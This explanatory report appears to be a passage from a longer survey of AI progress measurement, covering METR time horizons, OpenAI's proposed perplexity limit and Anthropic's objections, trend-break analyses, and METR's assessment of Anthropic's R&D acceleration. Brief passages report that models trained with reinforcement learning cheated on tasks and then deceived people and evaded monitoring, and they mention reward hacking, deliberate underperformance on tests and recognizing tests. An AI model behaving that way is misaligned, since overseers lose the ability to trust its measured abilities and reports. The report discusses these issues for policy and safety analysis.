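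Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, directly. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected time horizons did. METR's points thus appear to be a good measure of ability on these tasks, but the chart's labels between 2 and 30 minutes are misleading. Readers can still use the chart much as before to see how quickly models improved, but the corrected figure is better for judging how long a task GPT-4o could handle.

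The analysis does not contradict the exponential growth, because neither method uses release dates to estimate time horizons. It also assumes that METR's tasks are representative and its human times are sound, so the other criticisms still apply.

### Tasks of weeks and months

Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch there, or a steep one, and that METR's straight-line formula would not reveal it. In a flat stretch, time horizons could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the models, while in a steep one they could stall even as the models kept improving. Either possibility could affect the November 2026 chart, whose newest points are in this range.

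Cotra doubts that "length" means the same thing for such tasks. Several people can't usefully split up the search for one bug, because each step depends on the result of the last. But the builders of a month-long software project can write a plan, divide the work and build the parts at the same time, so the project may be a collection of shorter tasks. If every large project could be divided this way, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the pieces.

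Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people working on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. But AI agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) from very precise specifications. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons.

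Very long tasks also usually involve other people, whereas every task in METR's suite up to early 2026 was self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that the AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it would need no manager at all. METR's data could not distinguish between the two because it had no tasks in which the AI works with a person over several exchanges.

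One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long projects instead by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project that splits neatly into a hundred one-day pieces might take such a team only a few days. A proof that one mathematician has to think about for a year would still count as nearly a year, because adding people would hardly shorten it.

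## Perplexity: the measure proposed for limiting AI capability

Perplexity measures only how well a language model predicts existing text, so unlike METR's time horizon, it needs no specially written tasks or human timings. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using it to limit how capable AI companies let their models become. Anthropic replied in December with its own data and three objections.

### Calculating perplexity

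A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test a model, researchers take a text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each of the N tokens that actually followed. Then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

This loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. If a model always gives the true next token a probability of one quarter, the loss is −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives 1/2 to half of the true tokens and 1/8 to the rest also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

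Perplexity also measures compression. A program that predicts text well can store likely tokens in short codes and unlikely ones in long codes. For example, a token with a probability of one quarter needs two bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a compressor on a huge amount of data and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. Good prediction can require real ability, since a model can reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply or has memorized the answer.

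Speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977, and for decades it was the usual score for language models, which could do little except rank likely next words. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 35.8 in 2019 and GPT-3 scored 20.5 a year later. Once models could answer exam questions, people began charting their progress with those instead.

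### Why loss falls smoothly

In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

loss = a × C^(−b)

With b at about 0.05, as in that study, ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Better methods and data can lower the loss faster than this.

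The curve is smooth partly because loss reflects small improvements. A model that raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers its loss, even though it would probably still get the question wrong on an exam. Loss is also an average over many tokens, so when a model suddenly acquires a skill, the average changes only slightly. Researchers are less sure why the curve follows a power law. One common explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones, and models learn the common ones first.

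Because of this regularity, a company can estimate a large model's loss from small training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" and notes that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. Loss is a much worse predictor of particular abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

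### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models, all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The scores are for base models, which have only been through pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to teach it to reason, write code and complete tasks.

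The first two figures below appear in Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026), and the other two in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
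| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

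On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not name a first limit, an organization to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

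Perplexity has some clear advantages over benchmarks. The same set of code can be used to rank both GPT-3.5 and models released four years later, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections went from very hard to saturated in that time. Scoring needs no human grader or expert-written answer key, which could contain errors, because the next token in the file is the answer.

Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computation, such as the 10^26-operation threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report on their models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than that, according to the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company that learns to train more efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing a computation limit,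 but the model's loss will usually reflect the improvement.

Perplexity is less suited to measuring how far AI exceeds people. Even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do, so there is no useful human baseline. It is also unknown how low the loss can go. The minimum is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. On OpenAI's code, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 closed about half of the remaining gap if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

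### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

First, perplexity misses what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures are from the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

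| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably share much the same base model, in which case nearly all of the 22-point gain came from later training.

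Loss is still a useful indicator of capability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 received the long reasoning training given to o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a sharp drop in loss and a clear gain in capability over Claude Fable 5.2. The figures suggest that capability depends on both stages of training and that a limit on loss would restrict only one of them.

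Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure. According to a summary of the argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, a company could change its training method to make the loss worse without making the model weaker, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

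An auditor would notice that trick. A subtler one is to make the model underconfident. If it gave the right token a probability of 25% instead of 50% and spread the difference over thousands of other tokens, its perplexity would double from 2 to 4, though the right token would still be the most likely. An auditor could check for this by briefly retraining the model and seeing whether the loss fell quickly. Larsen and colleagues propose checks of this kind, along with inspections of the training data and code. They also point to harder cases, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. That might raise the ordinary loss, but a company could have good technical reasons for it.

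The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A model trained this way can earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

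How much this matters depends on whether companies are holding back on reinforcement learning now. If they already do as much of it as they usefully can, a limit on pretraining wouldn't lead them to do much more. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. They conclude that the limit would be incomplete, but they still favor it.

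### Tokenizers and test texts

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and each company has its own. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 and the word is one token, the perplexity on it is 16. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and the model gives each part a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any fixed limit.

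Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, since the total for the word is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 either way. Until companies do this on a shared text, their curves are hard to compare. Kaplan accepts that the heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, and oaoage adds that the slopes can. That is doubtful, because each improvement would look half as large for a model with twice as many tokens per word, though a bend in the curve would still appear at the right date.

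Changing tokenizers can also distort a single company's curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, the published difference of less than 0.01 understates GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4.

The score also depends on the text used for the test. OpenAI tested its models on code, so a model that learned a great deal of history or medicine might hardly improve its score. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may result from how it was measured.

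A model also does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on question-answering benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed text, because the training data differed between models. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this also holds for the largest models, progress comes mainly from better data, and changing the data makes loss on a single text hard to interpret.

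Contamination affects perplexity more directly than it affects most benchmarks, since a model can predict a memorized passage almost perfectly. Memorizing one token in twenty of the test text would lower a model's log-perplexity from 0.91 to about 0.86, a larger drop than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Testing on private code reduces this risk, but outsiders can't check the results. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organization could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset for all the companies.

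### When the chart becomes a rule

A company benefits from reporting a low loss on a published chart, but under a limit, a company near the threshold would benefit from a high one. Contamination of the training data with test text lowers the loss, so the company would have a reason to exclude anything resembling that text. Auditors would have to look for hidden ability instead of inflated scores.

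A rule also needs more precise measurement than a chart does. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is 0.02 wide. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, so the range equals about seven weeks of progress. An error of 0.02 would be hard to see on a four-year chart, but under a rule it could determine whether a company may train its next model.

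Research would continue while companies waited at the limit, and Larsen and colleagues warn that better training methods would accumulate unused. Capabilities could jump if the limit were lifted or a company broke it, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Even without this second limit, they favor a perplexity limit if an independent organization judges compliance, because the delay would be useful and companies could improve the rule later.

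Kaplan would track loss together with three other things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would have shown the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If a rule relied on these measures, a company could game them too, by testing its model with poor tools or too little computation. The model might also deliberately underperform, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing tests.

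## Has AI progress sped up?

The evidence for a speed-up varies among the charts in the earlier sections. The GPQA Diamond line flattens after December 2024. The frontier curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) bends upward in 2024, and METR's time horizon has doubled faster since then. OpenAI's perplexity figures show the sharpest change, falling much faster since February 2026, though a change of tokenizer may distort the older figures.

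GPQA Diamond is saturated, so the dispute is mainly about the ECI and the time horizon, which have no maximum.

### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a trend break by fitting two straight lines that meet at a date T:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The fit assumes that the index rises at one constant rate before some date and at another after it. It uses only the 17 AI models that set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates tested, April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

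A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since a straight line is a bent line with c = 0. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a fit for each extra adjustable number. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent one 43.6, where lower is better. The difference of 5.2 corresponds to odds of e^(5.2/2), or about 13 to 1, in favor of the bend. A stricter criterion gave odds of about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line scored better in 90% of them on the first criterion and about 80% on the second.

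The size and date of the speedup are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for its size runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89 to 116 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
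| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 117 to 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152 to 158 |

The frontier rose about 13 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4, about 1 point a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, and about 17 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of 8 points a year before the break therefore averages a fast stretch and a nearly flat one. On these figures, progress after April 2024 was only somewhat faster than in 2022, and much of the acceleration at the break comes from the slow period after GPT-4.

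But the figures for 2022 are uncertain. GLaM's interval is 27 points wide, which is more than the whole rise from GLaM to GPT-4. To include models from before 2023, Epoch AI had to accept some with only three benchmark scores, and it advises caution with these estimates. It also reports that leaving these models out hardly changes the conclusion. This is expected, because the slow period then consists mostly of the year after GPT-4, when scores were flat.

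### Eight curves on four measures

Progress can also speed up gradually, and Epoch AI's first analysis did not test for that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. The curves between them were a line with one bend, several smooth curves that steepen over time, and a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

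Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests, including MATH, FrontierMath and practice AIME papers
- an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The curve with the smallest average error ranked best. Epoch AI also tried versions of the data with one value per day, because a company that releases small updates more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster.

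On the first three measures, the single straight line did worse than curves that allow for a speedup. The pair of lines did best overall, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test favors acceleration but doesn't establish its shape. A gentle upward curve and a hyperbola can look almost the same over three years, but they imply very different results for 2030.

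On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best. Models on that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a bend.

The three positive results are not fully independent. FrontierMath and the practice AIME papers count toward both the mathematics index and the ECI, and all three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to grade. The choice of the winning pair of lines also relied partly on hindsight. Testing on later data guards against fitting the numbers too closely, but few forecasters in 2024 would have thought to give reasoning models their own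 line.

### Lasting change, one-time gain or effect of the scale

The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the bend, but several things changed within a few months, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. Companies did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and users allowed them more computation for each answer.

The faster pace could last if these methods keep improving at the same rate, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that it probably won't. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computation. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%.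 After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total training computation.

Companies may have used up much of this room in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released that April, took about 10% as much computation as pretraining. Three months later, a slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 implied 100% for that model, though Epoch AI thinks the true figure was lower. If this were the whole explanation, progress should have slowed by late 2026. METR's November 2026 measurements show no return to the old seven-month doubling time, which counts against the theory, but the post's deadline for a slowdown has not passed.

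AI assistance with research probably doesn't explain why the ECI began rising faster in 2024. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the change came at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help researchers much. AI assistance could still be a cause of any later speedup.

The bend could also come from the ECI's scale, since a different formula could fit the benchmark scores equally well and place strong models closer together. If each point above 127 counted for only half as much, the two rates would be about equal and the bend would almost disappear, though every model would keep its rank. The best evidence against this explanation is that Epoch AI also found a bend at October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which uses a scale based on human working time. The speedup there was 40%, compared with 85% on the ECI. Something probably did change in 2024, but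 the size of the change depends on the scale.

### A model in which progress levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, so by this account growth was already slowing.

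They then proposed a more detailed model, in which a system's time horizon h is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what the model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning" for what reasoning training adds. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. In the fit, the base part grew fastest in November 2024, as reasoning models were arriving, and the reasoning part was projected to do so in June 2026. The product of the two can look like one long exponential because the reasoning part picks up as the base part levels off. In this model, growth ends once the reasoning part also levels off, unless there is another advance as large as reasoning.

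The table gives each fit's errors. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, the typical size of an error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
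| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison is biased toward the single S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted that curve by minimizing errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. A five-minute error is about 3% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 162 minutes, but more than a hundred times GPT-2's two seconds. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models, and the curve can be badly wrong about the first several years without adding much to the total error. The S-curves also have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, and Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

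The single S-curve failed within weeks. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point. This one was steepest in mid-2025, when the leading models had time horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so its ceiling must have been about 200 minutes (3.3 hours). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a lower limit of 5.3 hours. The two-part model lasted longer, with forecasts that stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. But even the exponential was too low. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 gives about 8 hours for November 2026, by which time the best models had reached about a working week, roughly five times as long.

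The paper's mathematics is also awkward for anyone who wants to explain a speedup. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified model, the product of several S-curves that level off one after another. If σ is the standard S-curve and the components pass their steepest points at regular intervals α, the product's proportional growth rate at time x is

Σᵢ (1 − σ(x − iα))

Each term falls from 1 to 0 as its component levels off. With three components, the growth rate starts near 3, then falls to about 2, then 1, then 0, so the product's growth on a logarithmic axis can only slow down. The fitted model's growth can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and a great deal later.

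Their broader point holds even though the forecasts failed. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to expose how fragile forecasts of it are. Past growth depended on new methods arriving before the old ones stopped producing gains, and a curve fitted to release dates cannot show whether that will continue.

### What "twice as fast" means

Companies have begun to tie safety rules to the speed of AI progress, so how that speed is defined has practical consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure: choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model departs from it. The choice of measure and baseline can determine the result of the test.

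A ratio of two rates depends less on the choice of scale than a percentage of an ECI score does. If Epoch AI had fixed GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, both rates would have doubled and the ratio would still have been 1.85. Moving the scale's zero wouldn't change the ratio either. The ratio does change if the new scale stretches some parts more than others, as a logarithm does. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months, from one hour to two, four and eight. Progress is constant on a logarithmic axis, but the gains in hours are one, two and four, so the rate doubles every seven months without any trend break.

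"Twice as fast" can mislead even on a logarithmic axis, because here it means twice as many doublings each year. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, time horizons triple annually at 8 points a year and grow eightfold at 15 points a year.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Progress in 2025 was more than ten times as fast as in the flat year after GPT-4, but 1.85 times as fast as over the whole period from December 2021 to April 2024. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it, Anthropic's rule uses a demanding baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Using the fastest earlier rate prevents a slow baseline year from triggering the rule.

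### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a second speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

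The published part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period is nearly the same as the fast period in Epoch AI's analysis, so this speedup comes on top of the one in 2024.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
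| ECI | December 2021 to April 2024 | April 2024 to December 2025 | 1.85 |
| METR's time horizon | Before October 2024 | After October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, all developers' models | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.4 |

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and its alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. One of its explanations for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding the rivals' scores could distort the comparison.

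A similar disagreement came up in the spring of 2026 over Claude Mythos. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that Mythos represented six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index but was on trend on Epoch AI's. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, and the second converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale to include OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos was a leap for Anthropic, which had been behind, but much less of one for the field. Anthropic had also assigned 130 points to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training computation.

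Later models make it less likely that the speedup is due to chance. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's unreleased models are also above the old trend, and the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. However, METR's time-horizon chart doesn't clearly confirm a second bend. The doubling time METR reported in November was no shorter than its January figure for models released since 2024, although it had changed the tasks in between.

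METR guesses that AI doing research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, while other factors mattered more in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tested whether this is plausible by calculating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. Suppose that added computation contributes c to yearly progress and better methods contribute s. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, total progress doubles only if the contribution from methods rises from s to 2s + c, a factor of

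2 + c/s

The rate of discovering better methods must triple if computation and methods matter equally, or rise 2.5-fold if computation matters half as much as methods. Better methods require experiments as well as ideas. In a simple economic model where experiments and ideas matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computation takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labor, then raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first.

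Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But such reports are often too high. In the spring, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the figure at 1.6 times, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of perhaps 1.2. If the real gain is still far below tenfold, then progress has not doubled, AI caused less of the speedup, or the economic model is wrong. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

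Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but readers must largely take that finding on trust too.

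METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. A finding of rapid progress may please investors, but it also brings Anthropic closer to its own safety threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

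### How earlier forecasts turned out

Extending a trend line is a forecast, and several recent forecasts of this kind can now be checked against results. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at that point had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. The 20th and 80th percentiles of Cotra's forecast were 15 and 40 hours.

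By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December. METR's November result, about a working week, is at the top of the January range but well below the March figure. In January, Cotra also predicted an ECI of 169 by the end of the year, which looks slightly high because the best score in September was 162.5.

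Most of the error in the time-horizon forecast came from the choice of baseline period. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time would give 16 hours a year later, while the 3.5-month doubling time seen since 2024 would give 54 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the actual result was much closer to the faster trend. The speedup that began in 2024 had therefore lasted through most of 2026, at least on METR's tasks.

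Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Corrections to the test explain some, but not most, of that error.

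Other reviews found more mixed results. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in the survey that predicted FrontierMath's 2025 score almost exactly was also right for RE-Bench, but 20 points too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench. For OSWorld, people expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, so an error in the growth rate had less time to compound.

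At least one prominent forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence, included numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The 65% figure came from averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and the median prediction gave 84%.

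## Benchmark charts compared with AI at real work

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Two days later, METR reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the two kinds of data and concluded that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

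### What OpenAI and Google published

The report behind OpenAI's figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they still perform unevenly. The tasks are ones that researchers chose to hand to an agent in the course of their work. An agent succeeded if it completed the task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

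| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks, but here researchers delegated different work in October than in March. The rise could therefore come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

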